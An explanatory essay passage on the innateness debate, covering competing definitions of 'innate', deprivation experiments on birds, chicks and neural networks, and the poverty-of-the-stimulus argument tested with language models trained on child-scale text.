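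Asking whether a process is open or closed makes universal traits easier to test. Researchers cannot raise children without water, but they can check whether the process that produces a trait also produces different outcomes. However, the answer depends on how finely they divide processes. General learning can have many outcomes, so it is open. But if learning about thirst by drinking counts as a separate process, it has only ever had one outcome and looks closed.

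### Twenty-six definitions

Mameli and Bateson collected 26 definitions of "innate" and judged each by whether it was useful to science and whether it fitted what people ordinarily call innate. They relied on what seemed to be widespread intuitions about ordinary usage because they had not surveyed anyone.

On some definitions nothing is innate. If an innate trait is one that genes produce alone, there are none, because genes do nothing without an environment. On others everything is innate, since genes influence every trait, and every trait is insensitive to something. A baby's limbs grow the same way however much television the mother watches. Mameli and Bateson rejected other definitions because they used unclear terms, such as "genetic information" or "normal development". Eight definitions remained, and they compared these using a set of examples. Four of the examples show how much the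 definitions disagree:

| A trait is innate if it ... | Normal human limbs | An osprey's fishing | The belief that water is a liquid | Phenylketonuria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| reliably appears at a particular stage of life | Yes | Yes | To some extent | Yes |
| can be altered only by environments foreign to the species' evolution | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| comes neither from a mechanism that evolved to produce different traits in different environments nor from the effects of an environment foreign to the species' evolution | Yes | No | No | Yes |
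| is something that other useful traits depend on | Yes | To some extent | Not really | To some extent |
| has an evolved mechanism protecting its development | Yes | To some extent | Not really | No |
| has an evolved mechanism protecting it once it has developed | To some extent | No | Yes | No |
| is typical of the species | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| spread through natural selection acting on genetic differences | Yes | Yes | Possibly | No |

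Ospreys learn to snatch fish from the water through long practice, and phenylketonuria is a rare genetic disorder that a special diet can prevent. In the ordinary sense of the word, human limbs and phenylketonuria are innate and the other two traits are not. Testing whether a trait is typical of the species gives the right answer only for limbs. It wrongly counts the two learned traits as innate because they are universal, and excludes phenylketonuria because it is rare.

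The definition in the third row gives the ordinary answer in all four cases, but it fails in others. Male and female turtles have different mating behaviour, and which one a turtle develops depends on nest temperature. By this definition the behaviour is not innate, although most people would say it is. Mameli and Bateson found no principled way to choose among the eight.

### Do the properties go together?

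Which property scientists meant by "innate" would matter less if traits tended to have either most of the eight properties or hardly any. Mameli and Bateson suggested checking this by counting how many of the properties each of a large number of traits has. Scientists could still roughly distinguish innate traits from others if the counts were mostly high or low, but not if they were spread evenly. Mameli and Bateson had no systematic data and thought that the answer might differ between, say, insect behaviour and human thought.

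Griffiths argued in 2002 that there is no good reason to expect the properties to occur together. The nineteenth-century biologist August Weismann had expected them to, because he thought that only hereditary material could produce adaptations or make development stable, and that the environment only disturbed development. But environments can also make development stable, so hereditary material is not the common cause he took it to be. Nicholas Shea concluded in 2012 that recent biology also counts against the properties occurring together. He thought that one property was an especially unreliable sign of another in humans, who inherit culture as well as genes.

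Khalidi (2015), in *Innateness as a natural cognitive kind*, defends the opposite view, though only for the mind. He lists nine properties of innate capacities, including early appearance, stability across environments and presence in all cultures, and argues that some of them cause others. For example, if a capacity needs little input, it should develop in many environments. In one experiment, chicks raised in circular, rectangular or C-shaped cages were equally good at using the shape of a space to get their bearings. The experimenters inferred that the chicks needed little or no experience of corners to do this. Khalidi also expects a capacity that is stable across environments to appear in every culture. He cites a study of how English and Mandarin speakers distinguish objects from substances. It found differences between the two groups in tasks involving language, but not in at least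 some tasks without it.

Much of Khalidi's evidence consists of inferences that psychologists already make, and many of his examples come from a single nativist research programme. This does little to answer critics who complain that researchers make such inferences too readily. His list also differs from Mameli and Bateson's, for instance by leaving out being an adaptation, because some innate disorders are harmful. He could therefore be right that his nine properties occur together even if their eight do not.

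Stability can make a trait appear in all cultures, but the argument from universal presence infers stability from presence, and unstable traits can be universal too. Suppose that 20 of 100 traits are stable across environments and that all 20 appear in every society. Suppose that half of the other 80 do too, because every society provides the experience they depend on. Then 60 traits are universal, and only 20 of them, or one in three, are stable. Learning that a trait is universal raises the probability that it is stable from 20% to only 33%.

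Khalidi accepts that culture can produce the same pattern, so it would be rash to infer that reading and writing were innate even if they spread to every culture and people acquired them very reliably. He argues that innateness could still be a real category, just as the mineral jadeite is real even though nephrite, the other mineral sold as jade, looks like it. His argument defends the concept of innateness but does not make universality a better test for it, because universality still cannot distinguish innate traits from those that culture produces, just as appearance cannot distinguish the two minerals.

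### What people count as innate

Griffiths and his colleagues suspected that people conflate these properties because of how they ordinarily think about animals. In many cultures, people assume that each species has a hidden essence that makes its members what they are. People who assume this should expect an innate trait to be typical of the species, fixed regardless of environment, and useful. The birdsong questionnaires varied these three features separately. Typicality and fixity each made people more likely to call a song innate, and usefulness had a smaller effect. The pattern was much the same in a later questionnaire, in which people judged whether the trait was "in the DNA".

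Bateson's worry about switching between meanings of "innate" therefore applies to the argument from universal presence. Someone who learns that a trait is typical of humans may call it innate and then assume, without evidence, that upbringing cannot change it.

A reanalysis of scientists' answers found no significant differences between psychologists, linguists and biologists, but biologists rated the concept of innateness as less important to their field than the others did. People were also just as likely to call a bird's song innate when told that the bird learned it as when the same process was described in terms of neurons, contrary to what primitivism predicts. But the sample of scientists was small, and questions about birdsong may be a poor guide to how researchers think about their own subjects.

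There is also some evidence that people can avoid the confusion. When Knobe and Samuels told participants how the descriptions differed and asked them to justify their answers, those answers became more systematic.

### Should scientists drop the word?

Griffiths and Machery think that scientists should give up the concept of innateness, as physicists gave up the idea that a projectile falls when it runs out of force. They and other eliminativists argue that the concept has too many meanings, encourages bad inferences from one meaning to another, and distracts researchers from the environment's less obvious effects. They would still allow the word, but only with the status of a phrase like "in the blood", which nobody now uses as a scientific term. O'Neill's proposal to state the environments does not satisfy them, because they think the word "innate" adds nothing once a researcher has said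 which differences in upbringing a trait withstands.

The philosopher Fiona Cowie has criticised nativism at length, but she would keep the concept of innateness as it is. She argues that vague concepts can be fruitful and that this one has been, above all in the work Chomsky inspired on how children learn language. She therefore thinks philosophers should hesitate to demand more clarity than scientists need. *Nature, nurture and the instinct to learn*, a paper on birdsong, argues that opposition to the concept has seriously hindered the study of how behaviour develops. Mallon and Weinberg also defend the concept in *Living with innateness (and environmental dependence too)* (2008), provided that scientists use their definition.

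Cowie's argument would be stronger if we knew how the same research would have gone without the concept. A large amount of research does not show that the concept behind it is sound. Between 1900 and 1920, psychologists in the United States and England published more than 600 books and articles on instincts, and they listed anywhere from two to 110 human instincts. Few people cite this work today except as a failure. But the eliminativists cannot show that dropping the concept would have produced better research either.

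The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Innateness and Contemporary Theories of Cognition* holds that we can ask what is innate without agreeing on a definition, just as we can ask what we know without a theory of knowledge. This works well enough for human limbs, which are innate on nearly every definition, but badly for beliefs that everyone has had the chance to learn, because whether those are innate depends almost entirely on the definition.

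## Deprivation tests: what develops or is present without the relevant experience

Researchers cannot withhold the experiences that all children share, but they can run deprivation experiments on animals and neural networks. They raise the animal or train the network without an experience that might teach a trait, then check whether the trait appears anyway. If the trait was learned from that experience, it should be missing.

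### Songbirds raised without song

Konrad Lorenz and Niko Tinbergen founded ethology, the study of behaviour as a product of evolution, in the years around the Second World War. Early ethologists relied heavily on deprivation experiments. They could raise a songbird from the egg without letting it hear its own species, then listen to what it sang the following spring. If it sang its species' normal song, they called the song innate.

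The American psychologist Daniel Lehrman objected in 1953 that this conclusion goes too far. The experiment shows only that the bird did not need to hear other birds. The bird still had many other experiences, including hearing itself practise. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lehrman collected cases of species-typical behaviour that appeared even in isolated animals but still depended on feedback from the environment. For example, chicks peck soon after hatching, and Lorenz thought they were born with the tendency. But the psychologist Zing-Yang Kuo had traced pecking back to movements that the embryo makes inside the egg, and isolating a chick after it hatches comes too late to prevent those movements. *how not to identify innate behaviors* makes a similar point about a hypothetical chick that is conditioned to peck before it hatches. Researchers who began the experiment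 at hatching would wrongly classify the pecking as innate.

Suppose three explanations of a bird's song seem equally likely: the song is innate, the bird learns it from other birds, or the bird learns it by listening to itself. If isolated birds still sing the song, they did not learn it from other birds, and the probability of each other explanation rises from a third to a half. The result supports innateness, but it gives equal support to the idea that the bird learns by listening to itself.

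Tinbergen came to agree with Lehrman. In 1963 he wrote that an experimenter can correctly state the conclusion of a deprivation experiment only "in negative terms", by saying which part of the environment turned out not to matter. He also called describing behaviour as innate "heuristically harmful". Each deprivation experiment therefore tests canalization against only one factor.

A trait that fails to appear is just as hard to interpret. Chimpanzees of a certain age fear snakes even if they have never seen one. Chimpanzees that had no chance to learn to see did not show this fear at the usual age, but the reason may be that they had not learned to see snakes, rather than that the fear itself is learned.

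Lorenz replied to his critics in 1965 by changing what he called innate. He accepted that no trait is innate in itself, but argued that some of the information behind a trait can be. As with the ostrich's calluses, the question is where that information came from. If an isolated bird sings like the rest of its species, it cannot have learned the pattern from them, so Lorenz would say it inherited the pattern. This inference is better than the original one because, although the bird may need to practise, it cannot learn from its own early sounds what other birds sing.

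Lorenz's account has odd results when parents pass on information from their own recent experience. A water flea that detects chemical traces of predators while developing grows defensive armour, and its offspring grow armour even if they detect no predators themselves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the offspring's armour would be innate on Lorenz's view because they inherited the information, even though it came from their mother's experience and not from natural selection.

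By 1970 Lehrman accepted that natural selection favours genomes that lead to useful traits in a normal environment, as long as nobody assumed that experience plays no part in their development. He and Lorenz were by then closer on the facts than on the word "innate". *The instinct concept of the early Konrad Lorenz* maintains that Lorenz never gave up his sharp division between the innate and the learned.

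### Chicks that have seen only one object

Most laboratory animals are unsuitable for experiments that withhold visual experience from birth. *A chicken model for studying the emergence of invariant object recognition* explains that young primates, rats and pigeons need a caregiver, and that seeing the caregiver could shape their vision. Chicks can walk on their first day and can live alone.

The psychologist Justin Wood used chicks to test whether newborn animals can recognise an object from a new angle. His 35 chicks hatched in darkness, and experimenters wearing night-vision goggles moved each one to its own white chamber with screens on two opposite walls. For a week, the only object a chick saw was a virtual one that turned back and forth through 60 degrees. Chicks become attached to, or imprint on, such an object and try to stay near it. In the second week, the screens showed the familiar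 object and an unfamiliar one at the same time for 20 minutes every hour, while cameras recorded which one the chick spent more time near.

The chicks recognised their object from all 12 viewpoint ranges Wood tested, 11 of them new. They did well even when the unfamiliar object was closer, pixel by pixel, to what they had seen before than the new view of their own object was. Wood concluded that the machinery for recognising objects from different angles is inherent in the newborn brain. His reasoning depended on assuming that a chick could not learn so much from one object.

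Wood and his colleagues later tested that assumption in *Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks* (Pandey, Lee and colleagues, 2024). They built a virtual copy of the chamber and recorded what a simulated chick would see as it moved around. They used these images, without labels, to train networks that started from random weights. Then they froze the weights and trained a simple classifier to distinguish the two objects using the network's internal activity. They trained the classifier on 11 ranges of viewpoint and tested it on the twelfth.

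Convolutional networks trained with five different learning methods scored between 68.5% and 82.6%, where guessing would give 50%. Transformers, which lack the built-in spatial assumptions of convolutional networks, also learned the task. The networks that learned from the order of the images mostly did well and badly on the same viewpoints as the chicks.

The team also measured how much the architecture contributed. An untrained 10-layer convolutional network scored 60.1%, and the best learning method raised this to 88.9%. An untrained 34-layer network scored 76.1%, and the same method added only 4.2 percentage points. A 4-layer network scored 52.5% before training, close to guessing, and 77.2% afterwards. So the architecture can supply much of the ability, but a network that starts with almost none of it can still learn.

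A single object provides a lot of experience because a moving chick sees it from many positions. Pandey and colleagues estimate that a newborn animal that takes in 10 images a second and sleeps half the time gets about 430,000 images on its first day. They withdrew Wood's original conclusion and now think that animals have an innate but much less specialised ability, a general one to learn from how views change over time.

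This comparison favoured the networks in one respect, because the classifier received labelled pictures of both objects and the chicks received no labels. The researchers therefore ran a version without labels, measuring how accurately each model could reconstruct pictures of the familiar and the unfamiliar object. Four of the five models did better with the familiar one. This result shows only that the chicks' experience was enough for some learner, not that chicks learn in the same way. Hatching in darkness also does not remove every source of training, since waves of spontaneous activity cross the retina before birth and might train the visual system.

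Other chick experiments show how much the results depend on which experience the experimenter withholds. In *The Development of Object Recognition Requires Experience with the Surface Features*, chicks recognised objects that had surfaces but failed with line drawings of the same objects. *Object permanence in newborn chicks is robust against opposing evidence* (2024) concerns the expectation that an object still exists when it is out of sight. Its 16 chicks, eight in each of two experiments, lived in chambers with no solid objects. Their food was loose grain, because a heap of grain does not keep its shape. As the title reports, the expectation held up against contrary evidence, which is harder to explain by learning than a trait that survives a lack of evidence. Yet Pandey and colleagues list object permanence among the abilities that chicks develop only if they see objects move slowly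 and smoothly. The expectation could therefore still depend on seeing such motion, even though it withstands contrary evidence.

### How general is the learner?

Chicks raised with one object also learn to recognise things by shape. In *Computational origins of shape perception*, Pandey, Wood and Wood (2025) tested whether transformers do the same, using 16 objects that combined four shapes with four colours. They checked whether a transformer's internal activity was more similar for objects of the same shape or of the same colour. Untrained transformers grouped the objects by colour. After training on 80,000 images from a virtual chamber containing one object, all but the smallest transformer grouped them by shape.

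They then withheld some kinds of visual experience, including some that no experimenter could withhold from a chick. When they shuffled the order of the images, the transformers did not learn shape. When they removed the views that a chick would get by turning its head or by walking around, most of the transformers learned shape only partially. Convolutional networks still learned shape from these restricted views, because their built-in spatial assumptions made up for some of the missing experience, but they did not learn it from shuffled images.

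The transformers also had help, because the programmers had in effect built in the information that colour is unreliable. During training, the program randomly altered the images, for instance by turning some of them grey or shifting their colours. When the researchers trained transformers on unaltered video from cameras worn by people, the transformers went on grouping objects by colour. Blurring, cropping or flipping the images did not change this, but removing or shifting the colours did.

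The researchers found that the larger transformers could learn shape without the artificial alterations if they were given something more natural, a simulated retina that detects colour mainly at its centre. But an animal's retina is innate, and the researchers modelled theirs on the human eye, not the chick's. Their experiments are good evidence that a learner does not need innate ideas of particular shapes. They also show that what it learns from the same scenes can depend on the eye it starts with.

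### Networks trained without faces

Faces suit deprivation tests because nearly everyone sees them from birth and parts of the human brain respond more to them than to other things. Monkeys raised without seeing faces did not develop the normal face-selective areas, but people blind from birth have such areas. Researchers can remove faces from a network's training data, as they have removed types of sentence from the training text of language models.

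In *The Face Module Emerged in a Deep Convolutional Neural Network* (2021), Xu, Zhang and colleagues removed every image containing a face from the training data of AlexNet, a convolutional image classifier from 2012. The network had no significant deficit in categorising faces or telling them apart. It also developed a group of units that responded more strongly to faces than to other objects, though less specifically than in a normally trained network.

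Tinbergen's rule applies here as well. The network had face-selective units without being trained on images of faces, but it had learned from many photographs of other things, and what it learned from them may also work for faces. The experiment is evidence that face-selective units can arise without experience of faces, but it does not show that the units were innate.

Baek, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks*, compared three training sets: 500 classes of photograph in which they could see no recognisable faces; ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs that includes faces but has no "face" class; and ImageNet with face images added. Training without faces made the face units less selective than those in an untrained network, and training with the added faces made them more selective.

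That looks like the effect of deprivation in monkeys, but ordinary ImageNet training also made the units less selective, even though its photographs included faces. The absence of faces is therefore not enough to explain the drop. The training task also seems to have mattered. The networks learned to sort images into labelled classes, and this training does less to keep faces distinct if no label depends on them.

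### Face units before any training

An experimenter can withhold all experience by examining a network before training starts. Song, Baek and colleagues (2020), in *Face-selective neurons arise spontaneously in untrained deep neural networks*, reported units that responded selectively to faces in a version of AlexNet with randomly rearranged weights. In a fuller report, Baek and colleagues (2021) gave 100 copies of AlexNet random weights and showed them pictures of faces, hands, horns, flowers, chairs and scrambled faces. On average, about 250 of the 43,264 units in the last convolutional layer (0.6%) responded significantly more to faces than to the other pictures.

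With so many units, some will pass any test by luck. The test used a probability threshold of 0.001 and did not correct for the number of units, so about 43 would have passed even if none distinguished faces from other images. Only about half of those would have preferred faces, so luck explains less than a tenth of the 250. The units also responded more to new sets of faces than to other objects, and more to whole faces than to scrambled ones. A classifier that used only the face units detected faces about as well as one that used the whole layer.

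Other objects also had selective units. In one comparison, 772 units preferred horns, 465 faces, 107 flowers, 63 chairs and 7 hands. The researchers found selective units for 39 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, including the gazania, a garden flower. Classes whose images produced similar activity in the network tended to have more selective units. The researchers concluded that a simple and distinctive layout, such as that of a face, is enough for an object to have selective units.

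*Category selectivity observed in the human brain is distinct from category selectivity* (Dipani and Ratan Murty, 2026) later applied a stricter test to 20 untrained networks, five random seeds for each of four architectures. To count as face-selective, a unit had to respond more to faces than to each other category separately, not just to their average. Each difference had to be more than seven times its standard error, a measure of how much it would vary by chance. The unit also had to show the same preference on a separate set of images.

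The trained networks reliably passed for faces, bodies and scenes, but no untrained network passed for all three. When Dipani and Ratan Murty lowered the threshold from seven to three, they found some selective units in the untrained networks, but the units' preferences did not consistently hold on the new images. They concluded that category selectivity requires training.

The two studies conflict less than they appear to. A threshold of seven will miss weak preferences, so the 2026 result does not show that random networks respond to faces and other objects in the same way. Baek and colleagues have good evidence that the responses differ, at least for their images. But a real preference for faces should survive a change of images, and the stricter test checks this better. Dipani and Ratan Murty found that even in trained networks, different sets of test images picked out very different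 units, whereas the face areas of eight people responded to 515 photographs in almost the same way.

### Number units and written digits

Also in 2021, the same laboratory reported units in untrained networks that responded most to a particular number of dots. *Visual number sense for real-world scenes shared by deep neural networks* takes this finding to indicate an innate mechanism that comes from the network's structure. The experimenters had used three sets of patterns, with between 1 and 30 dots. Such controls are necessary because number usually varies together with area and density, as Testolin, Dolfi and colleagues (2020) point out in *Visual sense of number vs. sense of magnitude in humans and machines*. A unit that seems to respond most to 20 dots may in fact be responding to their total area or density.

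*Emergence of Emotion Selectivity in Deep Neural Networks* describes how a preference for a number can arise without learning. Some units become more active as dots are added, others become less active, and a unit in the next layer adds up their activity. Suppose one unit's activity rises from 0 to 10 as the number of dots rises from 0 to 10, then stays at 10. Another unit's activity stays at 10 until there are 10 dots, then falls to 0 at 20 dots. A unit that adds the two gets 10 for an empty picture, 20 for 10 dots and 10 for 20 dots, so it appears to be tuned to the number 10. Random weights will produce some such combinations in any large network.

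Number units in untrained networks match real neurons poorly. In *Spontaneous representation of numerosity zero in a deep neural network*, most of these units preferred the smallest or largest numbers, while animals' neurons cover the middle of the range more evenly. The untrained units' responses also varied more than those of units in a network trained to recognise objects.

Whether any of this counts as innate structure depends partly on the definition. A network's endowment includes its initial weights, so everything in an untrained network is innate in that sense. But by that definition a preference for gazanias is as innate as a preference for faces. Locke similarly objected to tests that would make countless trivial propositions innate. The 100 copies of AlexNet shared an architecture but had different random weights. For any picture with a simple layout, a large enough collection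 of random filters will include some that respond more to it, so an experimenter who searches for face units will find filters that happen to respond more to the faces shown.

Written digits make the problem clearer because people invented them and have to learn them. Zhou, Chen and Wang (2022), in *Recognition ability of untrained neural networks to symbolic numbers*, showed handwritten digits to a two-layer network with random weights. Its units also preferred particular digits, and more than half of them preferred 0 or 5. These preferences are not evidence that the network had innate knowledge of written numbers.

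A random preference could matter if learning builds on it. Baek and colleagues found that networks trained with added faces had fewer face units than untrained ones but detected faces better, and they suggest that training sharpens the strongly tuned units and removes the weakly tuned ones. Counting units before and after training cannot confirm this, because the face units at the end may not be the ones that preferred faces at the start. Experimenters would have to follow individual units through training and check whether disabling the early face units makes faces harder to learn.

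## Poverty of the stimulus: arguing from what the input leaves out

Nobody can run a deprivation experiment on a child who is learning to talk, but the speech children ordinarily hear may already lack the sentences that would teach them some rule of grammar. If children hardly ever hear those sentences and all end up following the rule anyway, then they did not learn it from those sentences. This is the argument from the poverty of the stimulus, the main modern argument for innate knowledge of language. In terms of the likelihood ratio, it is meant to show that P(universal | learned) is close to zero.

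### The argument step by step

Yang, Bisazza and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument for Neural Language Models*, set out the argument roughly as follows:

1. A child learning a language has to arrive at one target rule out of many competing hypotheses.
2. What the child hears is limited and sometimes misleading, and does not rule out most of the competitors.
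3. Children reliably arrive at the target anyway.
4. It is not obvious how a learner with only general abilities could do this.
5. So children must have innate biases, specific to language, that guide them to the target.

The conclusion is stronger than the premises. "Not obvious how" describes our current understanding of learning, but the conclusion holds only if general learning could not produce the knowledge in question.

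Pullum and Scholz (2002), in *Empirical assessment of stimulus poverty arguments*, give a valid version of the argument. Children learn their first language either from data alone or with the help of innate information about language. A child learning from data alone cannot learn something without the crucial evidence for it. Children do learn things without the crucial evidence, so they must have innate information about language. The disputed premise is that children lack this evidence, which has to be checked against what they hear.

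Pullum and Scholz therefore ask a nativist to do five things for each supposed example: say exactly what children know, identify the sentences that could have taught them, and show that a learner relying on data would need those sentences, that children do not hear them, and that children acquire the knowledge. They illustrate this with the phrase "by and large". No other English phrase has the same structure, so nobody could work out that it is English without hearing it. A child who knew it was correct without ever having heard it would be a perfect example, but no such child exists. Pullum and Scholz examined four examples that linguists had actually proposed and concluded that none met all five requirements.

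The linguist Geoffrey Sampson objected that the argument is self-refuting, because if a linguist can find evidence that a rule belongs to English, a child could have used that evidence too. Pullum and Scholz reply that the evidence might be available to someone who searches millions of sentences but too rare for every child to encounter. Their reply answers the objection, but the argument then depends on how rare the evidence is.

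### Which auxiliary moves?

The best-known example is how English speakers form yes/no questions. To turn "The girl is tired" into a question, a speaker moves the auxiliary verb "is" to the front: "Is the girl tired?" At least two rules would produce this result:

- **First auxiliary:** move the first auxiliary in the sentence to the front.
- **Main-clause auxiliary:** move the auxiliary of the main clause to the front.

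The rules give different results when the subject contains an auxiliary, as in "The girl who can swim is tired." The first auxiliary is "can", so the first rule produces "Can the girl who swim is tired?" The main clause's auxiliary is "is", so the second rule produces "Is the girl who can swim tired?" Only the second question is grammatical. A speaker needs to know only the order of the words to apply the first rule, but must treat the whole subject, however long, as a unit to apply the second.

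Chomsky argued that children mostly hear short questions, which fit both rules, yet never adopt the first-auxiliary rule, even though it looks simpler. Stephen Crain and Mineharu Nakayama tested this in 1987 by having children aged three to five question a character called Jabba. For example, they told a child to ask Jabba if the boy who is watching Mickey Mouse is happy. Legate and Yang (2002), in *Empirical re-assessment of stimulus poverty arguments*, report that no child made the mistake that the first-auxiliary rule predicts. But the children often made other mistakes, and those under about four and a half were right only 38% of the time, compared with 80% for the older ones. The experiment is therefore better evidence that children avoid this wrong rule than that they master the right one early.

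There are also more than two possible rules. Legate and Yang point out that short questions fit a rule that moves the last auxiliary, or even one that moves the auxiliary whose position in the sentence is a prime number. A learner with no preferences would have to eliminate every such rule.

Even when children hear the critical questions, those questions are compatible with a rule that lets any auxiliary move. "Is the girl who can swim tired?" shows that the main-clause auxiliary can move, but not that the auxiliary in the relative clause can't. Parents rarely tell children which sentences are ungrammatical, but a learner who tracks probabilities can still eliminate the looser rule, because the absence of questions that move the relative-clause auxiliary would soon become evidence against it. If speakers could move either of two auxiliaries and chose at random, the probability of hearing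 seven correct questions in a row would be 1 in 128, or (½)⁷.

### How often children hear the critical sentences

Chomsky had said that a person might go through much or all of life without encountering the relevant evidence. To test this, Pullum and Scholz searched a collection of *Wall Street Journal* articles, and the 15th question they came to was of the critical kind. They estimated that such sentences make up at least 1% of questions. By their figures, even a child who hears relatively little speech hears 10 million words by the age of three. At four words per utterance, this is 2.5 million utterances, of which about 30%, or 750,000, are questions. If 1% of those are of the critical kind, the child hears 7,500 of them.

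The *Wall Street Journal* is written differently from how parents talk to children, so Legate and Yang counted sentences in recordings of adults talking to two children, Nina and Adam. In 66,871 sentences, they found no critical yes/no questions and 18 critical questions beginning with words like "where" and "what". One was "Where's the other dolly that was in here?" The first-auxiliary rule would have moved "was" instead of "is". Fourteen of the 18 questions were in Nina's recordings, where they made up 0.03% of 46,499 sentences.

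Legate and Yang judged whether this is enough by comparing it with another problem that children solve at about the same age. English-speaking children stop leaving out the subjects of sentences at around three. Linguists have argued that children learn to do so from sentences like "There is a cat", where "there" fills the subject position without referring to anything. These sentences make up about 1.2% of what adults say to children, 40 times the rate of the critical questions. Legate and Yang concluded that the critical questions are too rare to explain what children know.

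Their comparison is a good idea, but it assumes that one example is about as informative in one problem as in the other, and that children have no other evidence. A low rate can also add up to many examples. If a child hears 2.5 million utterances by age three, 0.03% of them is about 750. King (2024), in *Large Language Models and the Rationalist-Empiricist Debate*, cites a much lower estimate by Sampson, who searched a collection of British English that included conversations between parents and children and put the rate at about one example every 10 days, or about 110 in three years.

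The estimates range from about 110 to 7,500 examples. All of them count against Chomsky's claim that someone might never encounter the evidence, at least if questions with "where" and "what" are included. But nobody has shown how many examples a child needs. Pullum and Scholz asked whether 750 would be too few, and Legate and Yang admitted that linguists were far from being able to give a number.

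### Indirect evidence

The counts so far cover only direct evidence, meaning examples of the construction the child has to learn. Children also get indirect evidence from related constructions. For example, a child who hears "The girl who can swim is tired" followed by "She is tired" has a reason to treat "the girl who can swim" as a single unit. If enough sentences show that English is built from such units, a rule that ignores them becomes less plausible, even if the child has never heard a complicated question.

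The argument from poverty of the stimulus requires that learners need the critical sentences, and indirect evidence casts doubt on this. Pullum and Scholz did not challenge the requirement for questions, and Legate and Yang's calculation depends on it. If children can generalise from the rest of the language, the number of critical questions they hear matters much less. In *Exploring the richness of the stimulus*, Sampson (2002) holds the plainest form of the empiricist view, that the language people grow up speaking reflects the structure of the samples they hear.

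But indirect evidence only helps a learner with an inductive bias towards the right generalisation. A learner may work out from simple sentences that they contain units, but it does not follow that the rule for questions refers to those units.

### Some bias, or a bias about language?

Both sides accept that every learner needs some inductive bias, so a nativist about language has to show that children have a bias specific to language. A child might prefer rules about units to rules about word order because people group things into units when they look at a scene or plan an action. This preference could be innate without containing any information about grammar. Pullum and Scholz's version of the argument leaves out this possibility, because its first premise is that children learn language either by ordinary general methods or with innate linguistic information. They accepted this premise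 for the sake of argument and noted that it may be false.

Experiments on neural networks show that changing the training objective can change which rule a learner prefers, even when the change has no grammatical content. Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, describe two studies that used the same training sentences. In 2018, Thomas McCoy and colleagues trained networks to turn statements into questions, and the networks learned a rule based on word order. Kabir Ahuja and colleagues later trained networks on a more realistic objective, modelling the language itself, and these networks generalised according to structure without being given a rule of grammar. Because the data were artificial, this result shows that a general bias can be enough in principle, not that it is enough for a child listening to real speech.

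### Innateness as a shortfall in the input

Khalidi's triggering account turns the poverty of the stimulus into a general theory of innateness. It treats a capacity as more innate the more information it contains beyond what experience supplies. At one extreme, a capacity develops with no relevant experience, which Khalidi calls a "null trigger". At the other, experience supplies all the information in the capacity, as when someone memorises a telephone number.

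Suppose, for example, that a child has to choose among eight rules that are equally likely at the start. Choosing one takes three yes-or-no answers, or three bits of information, because 2³ = 8. If what the child hears eliminates four of the rules, it supplies one bit, and the child must supply the other two. Nobody can list all the rules a real child might consider, though, and Khalidi accepts that degrees of innateness cannot be quantified exactly.

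Khalidi's triggering account handles the belief that water quenches thirst better than canalization does. People who drink water get all the information they need for the belief, so on this account it is hardly innate. A capacity could also be innate but rare if few people encounter its trigger.

Khalidi argues that language can be innate on this account even though children hear so much of it, because what matters is how much information they get about a particular rule. A child can hear millions of sentences and still get very little evidence about how to form questions with long subjects.

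One difficulty is that learners can get different amounts of information from the same input. A learner who attends only to neighbouring words will get less from a sentence than one who remembers how it began. So before we can say that the input falls short, we need to know what a learner without the supposed innate knowledge could get from it, and we can use language models to find out.

### Fodor's argument that nobody can learn a concept

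Jerry Fodor made an even more radical argument, which does not depend on what the input contains. He assumed that learning a concept means forming hypotheses about it and testing them. Suppose an experimenter shows people various shapes, and they have to work out that "dax" means "green or triangular". To test this hypothesis, they must be able to think of something as green or triangular, so they already have the concept. They learn only that "dax" stands for it. Fodor also thought that most concepts expressed by single words have no simpler concepts as parts. He concluded that even the concept of a carburettor is, in some sense, innate.

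*The end of radical concept nativism* makes three points in reply. First, if human minds can in principle carry out any computation, as many have thought since Alan Turing, then no new concept could add to what they can express, so learning a concept must be something other than expanding what a mind can express. Second, concepts may be made of simpler computations that are not concepts, much as a computer file is made of bits. Third, having a concept need not be all or nothing, because picking out one useful computation from all the possible ones takes information.

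The reply also explains how people with limited memories can gain new abilities. For example, a mind that could combine only five symbols at a time would be unable to form a thought that needs six. But if it named each of two groups of three symbols, it could combine the two names and form the thought.

This reply succeeds against the claim that nobody learns anything new, but on this view the basic capacity to express every concept is still there from the start. Locke objected to counting mere capacities as innate knowledge, and his objection applies to this capacity too.

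### Training language models on a child's share of words

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next word of a text. Large ones follow the rules of English grammar very well, but they train on far more words than any child hears. King puts the figures at about 10 million words a year for a child and 300 billion for a model. A model's success with that much text is little evidence of whether a child's input is too poor to learn grammar from.

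Yang and colleagues therefore trained models on 10, 30, 50 and 100 million words. Estimates of what children hear by the age of five mostly fall between 10 and 50 million. In the three smaller collections, about three-quarters of the words came from transcribed speech, including speech to children and film subtitles, and the rest from simple written texts. Their test, PoSH-Bench, covers four phenomena that linguists have used in arguments from the poverty of the stimulus:

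| Phenomenon | Acceptable | Unacceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Question formation | Will the man who the boy did see leave? | Did the man who the boy see will leave? |
| Islands: clauses that a question word cannot come out of | Who did he trust after seeing Jack? | Who did he trust Jack after seeing? |
| Binding: which noun a word like "herself" refers to | The boy said the girl likes herself. | The boy said the girl likes himself. |
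| *Wanna*-contraction | When do you wanna laugh? | Who do you wanna laugh? |

These divide into nine subtypes, each with 500 sentence pairs. A model gets a pair right if it assigns the acceptable sentence a higher probability, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

To test learning from indirect evidence, the researchers used a program to remove direct evidence from the 10-, 30- and 50-million-word collections. They did this only for question formation and binding, because they could identify such sentences only for those two phenomena. The program removed any question whose subject seemed to contain a relative clause (a clause like "who can swim"), and any sentence in which at least two nouns or pronouns came before a word like "herself". It removed more than it needed to, about 0.2% of sentences for questions and 0.07% for binding. The researchers then checked 1,000 of the remaining sentences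 for each phenomenon and found no direct evidence for questions and six examples for binding.

They trained transformers, the type of network behind most current language models, with three random seeds for each collection. For comparison, they also trained a much simpler model that predicts each word from the previous four, using counts of five-word sequences. It has no means of representing the structure of a whole sentence. The scores, in per cent, were:

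| | Transformer, 10M words, filtered | 30M, filtered | 50M, filtered | 100M, unfiltered | Five-word model, 10M, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Islands | 68.2 | 72.0 | 72.2 | 81.5 | 58.3 |
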